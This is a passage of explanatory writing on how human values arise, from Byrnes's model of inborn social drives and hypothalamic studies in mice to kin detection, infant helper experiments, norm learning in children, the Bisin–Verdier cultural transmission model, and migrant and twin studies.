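Inborn circuits cannot easily react to thoughts, because thoughts consist of learned concepts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with almost no knowledge. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the circuits that genes specify, including the innate drives. Everything a person understands about the world is in the Learning Subsystem, in effect as a huge set of unlabelled patterns. These patterns form differently in each brain, so no gene can refer to a particular one. The 2026 preprint of the same work gives the example of the pattern that represents "someone insulting me", which somehow has to set off the right inborn reaction. Philosophers and computer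 scientists call this sort of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

His solution has four ingredients, and the spider is again the simplest case.

The brainstem contains crude detectors for certain sights, sounds and smells. One reacts to small things that skitter. It will react to a centipede but miss a spider that sits still, because it detects blobs and movement rather than spiders specifically. Other detectors react to faces, voices and the way people walk. Byrnes proposes that these all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem. He labels this signal "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of one's own species.

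He next describes short-term predictors, small learning systems that he places mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each predictor learns to forecast an inborn reaction from the concepts active in the cortex. Each time the spider detector fires, the predictor strengthens its link between the active concepts and the feeling of alarm. After enough practice, its forecast can set off the alarm without the detector, which is why the words "there's a spider behind you" make people jump. Similarly, thinking about an absent friend can switch on the signal for another person.

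The third ingredient is involuntary attention. If Anna is daydreaming about a holiday when a spider appears, her brain should not learn to be afraid of holidays. The detector therefore pulls her eyes and thoughts to the spider, and the predictor then learns from what she is thinking about. Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem also reduces learning to nearly zero when the relevant kind of attention is absent.

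The fourth ingredient deals with other people's feelings. Anna's cortex has learned a set of concepts for her own bodily feelings, and a predictor has learned which of them go with real pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes thinks that when she notices another person, her attention disconnects from her own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling active in her cortex at that moment is one she associates with the other person. The predictor responds to it as it would to one of her own. Because the signal for another person is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat the predictor's output as information about that person.

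Suppose the colleague then smirks at Anna and says that the new estate looks like a hearse. Anna has no inborn response to the word "hearse". Her cortex works out what the remark means and that the colleague feels some contempt for her choice. The colleague's face and voice have already switched on the signal for another person, so Anna's Steering Subsystem receives something much simpler, roughly "another person, displeased", which is enough to produce an unpleasant reward signal. Since she was thinking about the car at the time, she may like it slightly less the next morning.

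If Byrnes is right, social instincts can react directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or believes. This is because the Steering Subsystem has signals for pain, arousal and pleasure, but doesn't use information about things such as hearses or saxophones. This restricts the theory, and Byrnes thinks the restriction also fits everyday experience.

### Sympathy, approval and pride

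The same signals feed what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. It needs two further quantities. One records whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and the other is a brief jump in arousal that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Simplifying somewhat, the proposal is

social reward = (friend or enemy) × (arousal) × (how pleased the other person seems)

where the first term is positive for friends and negative for enemies. A friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's pleasure feels bad. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but the boss's mood has more effect because more depends on it. Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, according to whether the other person is thinking about you at the time:

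| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

He can explain the desire for approval without a separate drive for it. When someone makes eye contact or says hello, they get your attention just as they are thinking about you. So the circuit often responds to how people feel about you, and it teaches you to want their good opinion. He uses this to explain why compassion and the wish for admiration don't always go together. A person who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration. Someone who reacts to every distant voice but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming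 will mostly learn compassion.

Sympathy reward can also lead to unsympathetic behaviour. A friend's suffering feels bad, and either helping or looking away can stop the feeling. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, or an enemy who deserves it. With the same underlying circuit, one person may learn to value relieving pain and another to avoid hospitals. Byrnes thinks the wish to appear compassionate is part of why people don't look away more often.

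Approval reward matters more for the values people claim as their own. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) suggests that this reward probably fires thousands of times a day, even when nobody else is present, because imagining approval produces a weaker version of the reward from actual approval. He explains pride the same way. He thinks that someone saving up for a car over three months feels proud from the first week, and either tells friends about the plan or imagines telling them, so the saver gets some reward immediately as well as the car later. He also attributes much of people's willingness to follow norms to approval reward, which would make norm-following largely a learned result of a more general inborn drive.

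Byrnes uses this to explain why people endorse some of their desires and disown others. People often want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. A simple planner that wanted sweets would also want to keep wanting them, since that would help it get more. Byrnes proposes that people judge their own desires largely by how those desires would look to the people they like and admire. Desires that would impress these "friends and idols" feel like one's true self, and the rest feel like urges. When Anna told her colleague that economy mattered most, she may have been reporting the desire she endorsed and leaving out her liking for comfort because she saw it as a weakness.

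This explanation of why stated and revealed preferences differ is attractive but hard to test. Many people endorse desires that everyone around them mocks. Byrnes could reasonably answer that these people are imagining another audience, such as a dead philosopher or a character in a novel, and that approval is not the only source of endorsed desires. But unless researchers can identify the imagined audience independently, they could fit the theory to almost any case.

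### What studies of the hypothalamus show

Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems, the crude detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and of brief readings of other people's feelings. He considers the compassion/spite circuit much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the neurons that record whether someone is a friend or an enemy, but he guesses they are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. To find the signal for another person, he suggests locating a face detector in the brainstem and then examining each area it connects to.

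Animal behaviour offers some indirect support for the circuit Byrnes proposes. He cites experiments in which rats released trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with, and chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. As he points out, his circuit isn't needed to explain either result. Rats may simply find the squeak of a contented rat rewarding.

The best direct evidence for an inborn social drive concerns the need for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice for up to five days from the sisters they lived with, then reunited them. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent interacting afterwards. An hour together was enough to make up for five days apart. In this respect the need for company is like hunger, which grows without food and subsides after a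 meal.

Liu and colleagues recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small area of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when company arrived. Another group did the reverse. The researchers then used light to switch the cells on and off:

- Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek out more. The mice also avoided the place where it happened, which suggests that the activity was unpleasant.
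- Switching the isolation neurons off reduced the burst of contact after a separation.
- Switching on the reunion neurons had a similar calming effect on isolated mice, and the mice preferred the place where it happened.
- Switching the reunion neurons off did not make the burst of contact any larger, so either the method missed some of the cells or mice have other ways of registering that they have had enough company.

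Most of the reunion neurons inhibit other cells, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons. Others send signals to an area that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Dopamine levels there rose when the mice met again.

The experiments also showed that the drive responds to touch. When a perforated divider separated the mice, so that they could hear and smell each other but not touch, they reacted at reunion as if they had been alone. Isolated mice of one strain preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one. Running through the cloth tunnel thirty times reduced their later need for company, and soft touch quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons. A mouse evidently has a circuit that responds to gentle touch, which nearly always comes from another mouse, rather than an inborn concept of companionship.

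This is the kind of drive Byrnes describes, though he lists loneliness as a separate system from his compassion/spite circuit. The evidence also comes from female mice, and another strain showed no preference for the cloth. Such circuits can also be hard to identify. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, a second group of researchers found that temporarily silencing a set of preoptic neurons in isolated females reduced their interest in other mice, their calls and their mounting, while destroying the neurons reduced only the mounting. Other cells may have taken over the remaining functions, or the two methods may have affected somewhat different cells.

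### Recognising kin

Family feeling is a better test of the idea in humans because evolutionary theory makes definite predictions about it. A gene that leads its carrier to help relatives can spread because those relatives often carry the same gene. Children whose parents are related are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Ancestors who recognized their siblings, helped them and avoided mating with them would therefore have left more descendants.

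Nobody can observe relatedness directly. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argued that people could not learn which cues indicate it either, because a child would already have to know who its relatives were to find out which cues worked. The researchers concluded that some cues must be inborn, and proposed two. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which was very good evidence among human ancestors that the baby was your sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue to recognize older ones, since they weren't yet born when their older siblings were babies. They would have to rely on the second cue, which is how many years they lived with the other child while their parents were looking after them. The researchers proposed that the brain combines the cues into one estimate of relatedness for each person, a "kinship index", which affects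 both helping and sexual aversion.

Lieberman and colleagues tested this in several questionnaire studies with more than 600 people in total. Participants described their families and said how often they did favours for a particular sibling and how strongly they felt inclined to help. They also reported how disgusting they found the idea of sexual contact with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between a brother and sister they didn't know.

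Among people judging an older sibling, more years together went with more favours, a stronger inclination to help, more disgust and stronger moral disapproval. The correlations were all of similar size, roughly 0.25 to 0.4. Among people who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, altruism and aversion were high however long the two had lived together. Older siblings can have both cues, so the researchers could compare them directly:

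| Correlation with | Altruism towards a younger sibling (128 pairs) | Judging sibling incest wrong (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing mother care for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| The same, controlling for years together | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Years together | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, controlling for mother's care | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Years together predicted almost nothing once the researchers took the mother's care into account. If the two cues had influenced helping and aversion separately, their effects should have added up. Instead, one cue replaced the other for both feelings, and because the feelings are so different, this is the best evidence that both depend on a single estimate.

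People's beliefs about whether they were related made little difference. When the researchers tested each factor while controlling for the other, years together predicted most of the measures and belief predicted few. Even among people who knew that their sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, a longer shared childhood went with more altruism and more aversion. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise reported that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness.

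These results are correlations, and the researchers inferred what a child had seen of maternal care from family histories rather than observing it. Warm, stable families might also produce both long shared childhoods and strong moral views. Family stability would not easily explain, though, why Lieberman and colleagues found that disapproval of incest rose with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex one. But the samples for that comparison were small, with 47 people for opposite-sex siblings and 30 for same-sex ones, and *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the opposite pattern, also in limited data. There, years spent with a same-sex sibling, but not with an opposite-sex one, predicted disgust and moral judgement. The finding about a single kinship index therefore has better support than the claim that the aversion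 depends on the sibling's sex.

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that growing up together weakens sexual attraction. Early evidence seemed to confirm this. On Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective farms, children of the same age lived together in groups, and those from the same group rarely married each other. Couples whose families had raised them together from childhood to marry each other had fewer children and more divorces and affairs than other couples.

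The main criticism of the kibbutz evidence is that a low marriage rate doesn't show a lack of desire. Lieberman and colleagues noted that researchers studying such cases took figures from archives and used them as a proxy for attraction. Young people may avoid romance within a small group because it would cause trouble, because everyone considers it improper, or because they want to meet someone new. The sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutz groups, and many remembered being attracted to someone in their own group. The sibling studies avoid part of this problem by asking people about their feelings, but they can't rule out the influence of norms either. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that a large sample's judgements about which cases of inbreeding to avoid closely matched the genetic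 costs, but it couldn't establish whether a cultural norm produced the match.

Researchers also disagree about when sexual aversion forms between children raised together. Earlier researchers thought it formed during a short period in early childhood. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total years children lived together predicted aversion better than the age at which they began living together. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* argues that the first three years may still matter most, because siblings close in age play together more and seek care from the same adults at the same time.

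### The welfare tradeoff ratio

A kinship index could influence behaviour by changing how much another person's welfare counts. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe the mind as full of specialised systems, each with its own concepts, decision rules and internal quantities that regulate behaviour. (Byrnes also believes in inborn regulating quantities, but thinks that people learn nearly all of the concepts.) One such quantity is the welfare tradeoff ratio, w, which is the utility weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own. The rule is to help when

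w × benefit to the other person > cost to oneself

If w is 1, the other person counts as much as oneself, and if w is 0, they don't count at all. If w is negative, a person would give up something to make the other person worse off, which corresponds to Byrnes's setting for enemies.

A series of money choices can measure w. Suppose a researcher repeatedly offers Anna either some money for herself or £100 for her brother:

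| For Anna | For her brother | Anna's choice |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £100 | Brother |
| £30 | £100 | Brother |
| £50 | £100 | Brother |
| £70 | £100 | Herself |
| £90 | £100 | Herself |

Anna will give up £50 so that her brother gets £100, but not £70, so her w for him is between 0.5 and 0.7. Smaller steps would narrow the range. If she switches between £10 and £30 for her colleague, her w for the colleague is between 0.1 and 0.3. These choices also test whether w is a single number. If it is, she should switch only once in each series, and at the same proportion when the sums are ten times as large. If she gives up £50 for her brother's £100 but refuses to give up £500 for his £1,000, her w depends on the stakes.

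Such choices follow a regular pattern when averaged over many people. In 2006 the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them. The amount students said they would give up so that someone on the list could have $75 fell along a smooth curve the further down the list that person was. The money was imaginary, so this shows that closeness predicts what people say they would sacrifice. It is less certain how well w predicts unpaid help, because w is a fitted weight, and fitted weights for snacks and bets change with the way researchers ask. Anna might give up £50 for her brother but never drive him to the airport, because she values her time differently from her money.

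In the sibling data, the correlation of 0.32 between maternal care and altruism accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how much people help their siblings, which suggests how much the inborn part could explain. The rest must come from things like personality, circumstances, past quarrels, who lives nearby and errors in measurement. Kinship cues may well raise w for a sibling without fully determining it.

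### Do babies prefer helpers?

Moral preferences go beyond caring for kin and wanting company. The most famous evidence that babies have them came from a 2007 study by J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try repeatedly to climb a hill and fail. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each infant both characters and recorded which one the infant reached for. All twelve 6-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds chose the helper. They were too young to have learned any rule about helping.

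Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin on running the experiment, but they used animated videos and tested infants aged 14 to 16 months. Of the 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, of whom 567 provided usable data. In the social version, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

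If the laboratories divided the infants roughly evenly between the two versions, chance alone could move each result by about six percentage points either way. The study's results for the hill experiment are therefore consistent with a slight preference for helpers, but not with one anywhere near 93 per cent.

Another method has given a more positive result. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* used a scene with a ball and found that infants looked more at the helper. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives only one forced choice per infant. Earlier work also suggests that the ball scene has a larger effect than the hill scene. The infants did not reliably judge a character that sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. The network's ten-year review, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, acknowledges that current methods have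 limits that larger samples can't fix, so a failed replication may partly reflect the difficulty of getting babies to show what they prefer.

Even a reliable preference at eleven months might not be an inborn moral one. By that age, an infant has spent nearly a year depending on people who fetch, lift and feed, and ordinary learning from reward could make helpful behaviour attractive to watch. Preferring helpful behaviour is also very different from judging that helping is right. But failure to find a preference at six months does not prove that moral preferences are entirely learned, because inborn tendencies can appear later, as sexual attraction does. The layered account is consistent with this, since it places a feeling for fairness later in childhood. However, the older a child is when such a feeling appears, the more time other people have had to teach it.

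## How values pass from a culture to a person

Anna grew up with parents who scraped out jam jars and switched off the lights she left on, and she still thinks waste is wrong. According to the layered account, her upbringing gave her a terminal value that carries weight in choices like the one between the two cars. But it may have given her only a norm, which she follows because people she knows would disapprove if she didn't. She behaves the same way in either case as long as those people are watching.

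### From one act to a rule

Children can't copy everybody, since the people around them do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes two biases that may help them choose. A conformity bias leads people to adopt what most others in their community do, and a prestige bias leads them to copy high-status people. In experiments, children tend to copy high-status adults. But in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children under about five may not be tracking status. High-status people are often bigger and louder, and others look at them, so a child who pays attention to whatever stands out will copy them anyway.

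The number of people a child sees sharing also affects how much the child shares. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) reviews experiments in which children aged four to eight shared more after watching two or three people share on video. Watching one person share several times did not have this effect, which suggests that the children were learning what people in the group do and not just imitating an act.

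Children sometimes see one person do something once and conclude that everyone has to do it that way. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study of children in the Congo Basin, reviews research showing that three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object "correctly" once will protest when someone uses it differently. In similar experiments, children told a puppet things like "No, it does not go like this!"

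They may jump to this conclusion partly because people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment that Heyes cites, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said "that's not allowed". Adults also mix the two. When researchers taught them about a fictional hunting tool, the length they considered normal was a blend of the lengths they had seen most often and the lengths they had heard were good for hunting. A child who confuses the common with the right can learn a rule that nobody holds. For example, if every family on Anna's street had driven an estate car, she might have concluded that families ought to drive one.

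Schroeder and colleagues tested whether older children could work out the norms of an unfamiliar place. They asked 99 children aged nine to eleven, from the Boston area, how many people in their own neighbourhood would recycle, drop litter or keep a library book forever. The children also played a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much of a reward to give to another. They then saw a slideshow about "Neighborhood X", in which people behaved either well or badly, for example by cleaning up graffiti or spraying it.

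The two groups formed very different views of Neighborhood X, even about behaviour that the slides had not shown. The slides did not cover giving, but the better the children expected people there to behave, the more they gave to a child from that neighbourhood. Their willingness to help the experimenters afterwards still depended on what they thought of their own neighbourhoods. In less than an hour, they had learned how to behave in one place without becoming more or less generous in general. The children were nearly all white and mostly from well-off families, so others might respond differently. Still, the result looks more like norm-following than a change in terminal values, which would normally affect how they behaved elsewhere too.

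Adults also tell children the rules directly. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) describes how the psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards analysed records of everyday rule-breaking by Luo-speaking children in Kenya and American toddlers in a Poughkeepsie classroom. Both groups repeatedly heard instructions, commands and threats. Adults can also teach without meaning to. Heyes mentions that Western parents discussing a picture book with a child bring up fairness more often to explain why people in the child's own group deserve help than to explain why outsiders do.

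### How a rule acquires feeling

A person can know a rule without wanting to follow it, as a basketball fan who never plays may know the whole rule book. If approval is an inborn reward, as Byrnes thinks, it can supply the missing motive at first. Heyes explains how the motive could outlast the approval. She imagines a child in Victorian times who learns to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands to get smiles and attention. The bodily feeling of getting up therefore keeps occurring together with those rewards, and eventually it becomes pleasant in itself in that setting. The child now enjoys standing up for adults and would do it even if nobody smiled. (It may also become a habit that the child would find hard to stop.)

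Children can learn values by seeing others rewarded. A child who sees another child give away a toy and get a hug can learn that giving is worthwhile, much as rats and birds learn from watching each other feed.

Heyes thinks that disapproval of rule-breakers has an equally simple origin. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and surprises are often unpleasant. Most people follow their group's norms most of the time, so a violation is usually a surprise. A small child may dislike the surprise, and be unfriendly to the person responsible, before understanding that there is a rule.

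Brain studies provide some evidence for the role of approval. When people rate faces or music and then learn that others agree with them, the brain's reward system responds as it does to food or money. Disagreement activates areas that process punishment. These studies are about tastes, so they are only indirect evidence about moral rules. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment on moral judgement, in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "take" or "often". The participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained their word. A significant number also found something morally questionable in stories where nobody had done anything wrong.

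### Internalised norms and prudent compliance

Someone has internalised a norm when they follow it as an end in itself, without needing a reward or fearing a penalty. The philosopher Daniel Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, contrasts this with an incentivised norm. He imagines a driver who loves speed but stays under a 55 mph limit to avoid a ticket. If the limit goes up to 80, or she reaches a stretch she knows has no police, she speeds up. A driver who had internalised the limit would obey it on the empty road too. In terms of utility functions, complying with the norm has become a terminal value for that driver, with its own weight.

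An internal motive to follow a norm may carry little weight. Sripada and Stich accept that people who have one sometimes break the norm for gain, and that many also have selfish reasons to obey. So neither a single violation nor years of obedience can prove whether someone has internalised a norm. The evidence has to come from situations where a person loses something by obeying and has no selfish reason to obey, because they know that nobody who matters can find out and that the people involved will not meet again.

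People sometimes give up money even when they can expect nothing in return. The economist Robert Frank pointed to people who tip in a roadside restaurant they will never visit again, or return a lost wallet full of cash. Researchers can study such behavior under more controlled conditions with experimental games. In an anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet many cooperate.

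The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used a larger game with 240 people in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the investor lost 0.6 units while the group as a whole gained.

| | Payoff to the player |
|---|---|
| Everyone invests everything | 32 |
| Nobody invests | 20 |
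| The player keeps everything while the other three invest | 44 |

In one version of the game, players could pay 1 unit after each round to take 3 units from another player. Groups changed every round and players were anonymous, so those who punished a free-rider gained nothing if that person behaved better later. Even so, 84.3 per cent of players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five or more times. Players also invested far more than purely selfish players would, even when nobody could punish them.

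Sripada and Stich treat this as strong evidence of an internal motive. Heyes agrees that people are motivated to punish, but thinks that the games exaggerate how much. Players may find it hard to believe that they will never meet the others again, or may carry over reactions that are useful in ordinary life. They may also want to make a good impression on the experimenter, who can see what they do. Experiments in more natural settings find that people seldom accept a loss to punish a wrong done to somebody else when no one is watching. That is a good reason to be cautious about laboratory estimates of the weight people give to norms, though it doesn't explain the returned wallets.

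Sharing when nobody is watching is also ambiguous, because the person may care about the recipient and not about any rule. In an experiment with German children aged six to nine, described in the Congo Basin study, more children shared when the experimenter told them to share as they thought they ought to than when they could share as they wished. They evidently knew the norm but did not yet fully want to follow it. *Motivation Counts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared how Chinese children aged three and five shared rewards that the recipient had helped to earn and rewards that the recipient had not. The children shared more when the recipient had helped, but sharing made them happier only when the recipient had not helped and the sharing was therefore voluntary. A child can thus follow a norm reliably but get less pleasure from it than from a freely chosen kindness.

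### The Bisin–Verdier model

If children learn from their parents and from everyone else, it isn't obvious which values will spread over the generations. The standard model in economics comes from Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*. It has two types of people, a and b, who might be thrifty and free-spending. Each parent has one child, and children begin with no preferences of their own. A thrifty parent tries to teach thrift and succeeds with probability d_a. If the teaching fails, the child copies someone picked at random from the population, who is thrifty with probability q, the share of thrifty people. The chance that a thrifty parent has a thrifty child is therefore

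d_a + (1 − d_a)q

A free-spending parent has a thrifty child only if the parent's teaching fails and the child then copies a thrifty person. The probability of this is (1 − d_b)q, where d_b is the probability that the teaching succeeds and q is the probability that, if it fails, the child copies a thrifty person.

Suppose 30 per cent of people are thrifty, d_a is 0.5 and d_b is 0.2. One generation works out like this:

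| Parents | Share of all parents | Chance of a thrifty child | Thrifty children, as a share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.195 |
| Free-spending | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.168 |
| All | 1 | | 0.363 |

Thrift rises from 30 to 36.3 per cent. The general formula for the new share is q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b), so the trait whose parents teach it more successfully spreads. Copying people at random reproduces the existing shares on average. If d_a and d_b never changed, thrift would eventually replace the other trait.

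Bisin and Verdier's main result is that both types can survive because parents adjust their efforts. They assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents want their children to do well but judge this by their own preferences. Anna's thrifty mother can foresee that a free-spending daughter would enjoy her money, but she would still consider that life wasteful. So all parents want children like themselves, but teaching them takes effort, such as spending time with them or moving them to a suitable neighbourhood or school. Thrifty parents need to do less of this in a thrifty town, where their children can learn thrift from other people, than in a free-spending town, where they have to teach it themselves.

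Suppose each group's success rate is proportional to the other group's share of the population. The figures above fit d_a = (5/7)(1 − q) and d_b = (2/3)q. As thrift spreads, thrifty parents put less effort into passing on their values and free-spending parents put in more. The two rates are equal when about 52 per cent of people are thrifty, and the population ends up there from any starting mixture. This result depends on family and society being substitutes. If parents could teach thrift effectively only when the neighbours reinforced it, a majority might absorb the minority.

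The model helps explain why minorities can keep their values for generations, but it treats a trait as a single thing that a child either has or lacks. It works equally well whether parents pass on to their children a value, a factual belief or a habit of seeking the neighbours' approval, so telling these apart requires evidence about actual people.

### Sharing in eight societies

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of how local norms affect children's sharing. The researchers tested 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to city-dwellers in Berlin and Phoenix. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give one to an absent, anonymous person of about their own age. Before choosing, they watched a video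 in which a local adult commented on the two options. All the adults, and some of the children, heard that both were fine.

Among the adults, 54 per cent of the Americans shared, compared with 20 per cent of both the Hadza and the Shuar of Ecuador. In seven of the societies, House and colleagues then asked people whether a video praising generosity or one praising selfishness was more correct. People who chose the generous video were more likely to have shared. People were also more likely to have shared if others in their society chose it, whatever their own opinion, which suggests that local norms matter as well as personal convictions. But seven societies is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, including what people believe about strangers. Some people may also have adjusted their opinions to fit the choices they had already made.

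As the children got older, their choices became more like those of the adults around them, reliably so from about the age of ten. In six of the societies, other groups of children were told either that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the opposite. Hearing that sharing was right roughly quadrupled the odds that a child would share, and hearing that it was wrong cut them by more than 60 per cent.

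House and colleagues assigned the videos at random and kept the rewards the same, so neither genes nor material incentives can explain this effect. What an adult calls right can therefore change whether a child gives something up. The children may not have internalised anything, though, since they may have been doing what they thought the adult wanted. House and colleagues suggest this explanation for the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix, who responded to the videos but did not yet choose like local adults.

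### Immigrants' daughters and diplomats' parking

People who move between countries provide another test. They should take their values with them if culture gives them values of their own, but adapt to each new place if it gives them only norms that they follow for approval. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study of Hadza adults who moved from camp to camp while researchers measured how much they gave to a common pot. The average in a person's current camp, rather than what they had given before, best predicted their contribution. At least for this kind of giving, the Hadza seem not to have kept the norms of their old camps.

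In *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (2009), the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 United States census to study American-born women aged 30 to 40 with immigrant parents. They compared these women's working hours and number of children with how many women had jobs, and how many children women had, in their parents' countries in 1950. Women whose families came from countries where more women worked tended to work more themselves, and those from countries with larger families had more children. An increase of one standard deviation in the 1950 employment figure went with about 7.5 per cent more hours of work, and the same increase in the fertility figure went with about 14 per cent more children.

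This design is strong because the women all lived under American laws and in the American economy, so wages and childcare in their parents' countries no longer affected them directly. Fernández and Fogli also took account of factors such as education and the husband's income. Genes are an unlikely explanation, because women's work and family size have changed far faster within countries than genes could. But the design doesn't separate values from beliefs. One woman may stay at home because she values it for its own sake, and another because her mother told her that children suffer when mothers work. The effect was also stronger in ethnic groups that tended to live close together, so some of the women may still have been responding to an incentive, namely their neighbours' approval.

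In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied parking violations by United Nations diplomats in New York, who had almost no legal incentive to obey parking rules until late 2002 because immunity let them ignore fines. Kuwait's diplomats each ran up about 250 unpaid violations a year and Egypt's about 140, while those from Norway, Sweden and Canada had none. Diplomats from countries ranked as more corrupt generally had more violations. When the city began taking away the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, violations fell by about 98 per cent.

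These diplomats resemble Kelly's driver on a road without police. Those who parked legally despite their immunity had apparently internalised a norm, while many of the others changed their behaviour as soon as violations carried a penalty. But immunity did not remove every incentive. A Norwegian diplomat might have worried about a scandal at home, and a corrupt government may care less about its diplomats' tickets or send different sorts of people abroad. Fisman and Miguel also found more violations among diplomats from countries with a less favourable view of the United States, which suggests that attitudes to the host mattered as well as attitudes to rules. Diplomats also spend the working day among compatriots, so, like people in a Hadza camp, they may have been following the norm of the group around them.

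### Parents, children and twins

Unlike these studies, *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, 2012) compares individual parents with their own children, using a large survey of German households. Parents and children separately rated their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10 and said how far they trusted other people. Children resembled both their mothers and their fathers in both attitudes. They also resembled other people in their region, even after the researchers accounted for their parents' answers. This is roughly what Bisin and Verdier's model predicts, with the parents' influence corresponding to d and the region's to q.

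The study is good evidence of resemblance within families but isolates values less well than the migrant studies do. Parents and children share genes, and often money and neighbourhoods. Their answers are stated preferences, although Dohmen and colleagues point to evidence that such answers predict behaviour. Trust is also partly a belief. Someone who says most people can be trusted may have grown up among honest people and judged them accurately.

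Twin studies try to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If r_I is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_F is the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

genes = 2(r_I − r_F)

shared environment = 2r_F − r_I

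everything else = 1 − r_I

Suppose identical twins' attitudes to risk correlate at 0.25 and fraternal twins' at 0.15. Genes would then account for 20 per cent of the variation, shared upbringing for 5 per cent and everything else for 75 per cent.

In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009), David Cesarini and colleagues had about 460 pairs of Swedish twins make choices about gambles and charitable gifts. They estimated that genes explained roughly 20 per cent of the variation in each, and found little sign that shared upbringing had an effect. So Bisin and Verdier's assumption that children start with no preferences is a simplification, and some of the resemblance that Dohmen and colleagues found is probably genetic.

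Parents and culture could still matter a good deal. "Everything else" includes measurement error, which is large when people make only a few choices, and anything parents do that affects their two children differently. Couples also tend to have similar attitudes, as Dohmen and colleagues found, which can make fraternal twins more alike genetically and bias the estimates. Above all, the twins were all Swedish, so the method can't detect the influence of anything Swedish culture gave to every one of them. Culture could explain most of the difference between Swedes and the Shuar even if genes explain a fifth of the differences among Swedes.

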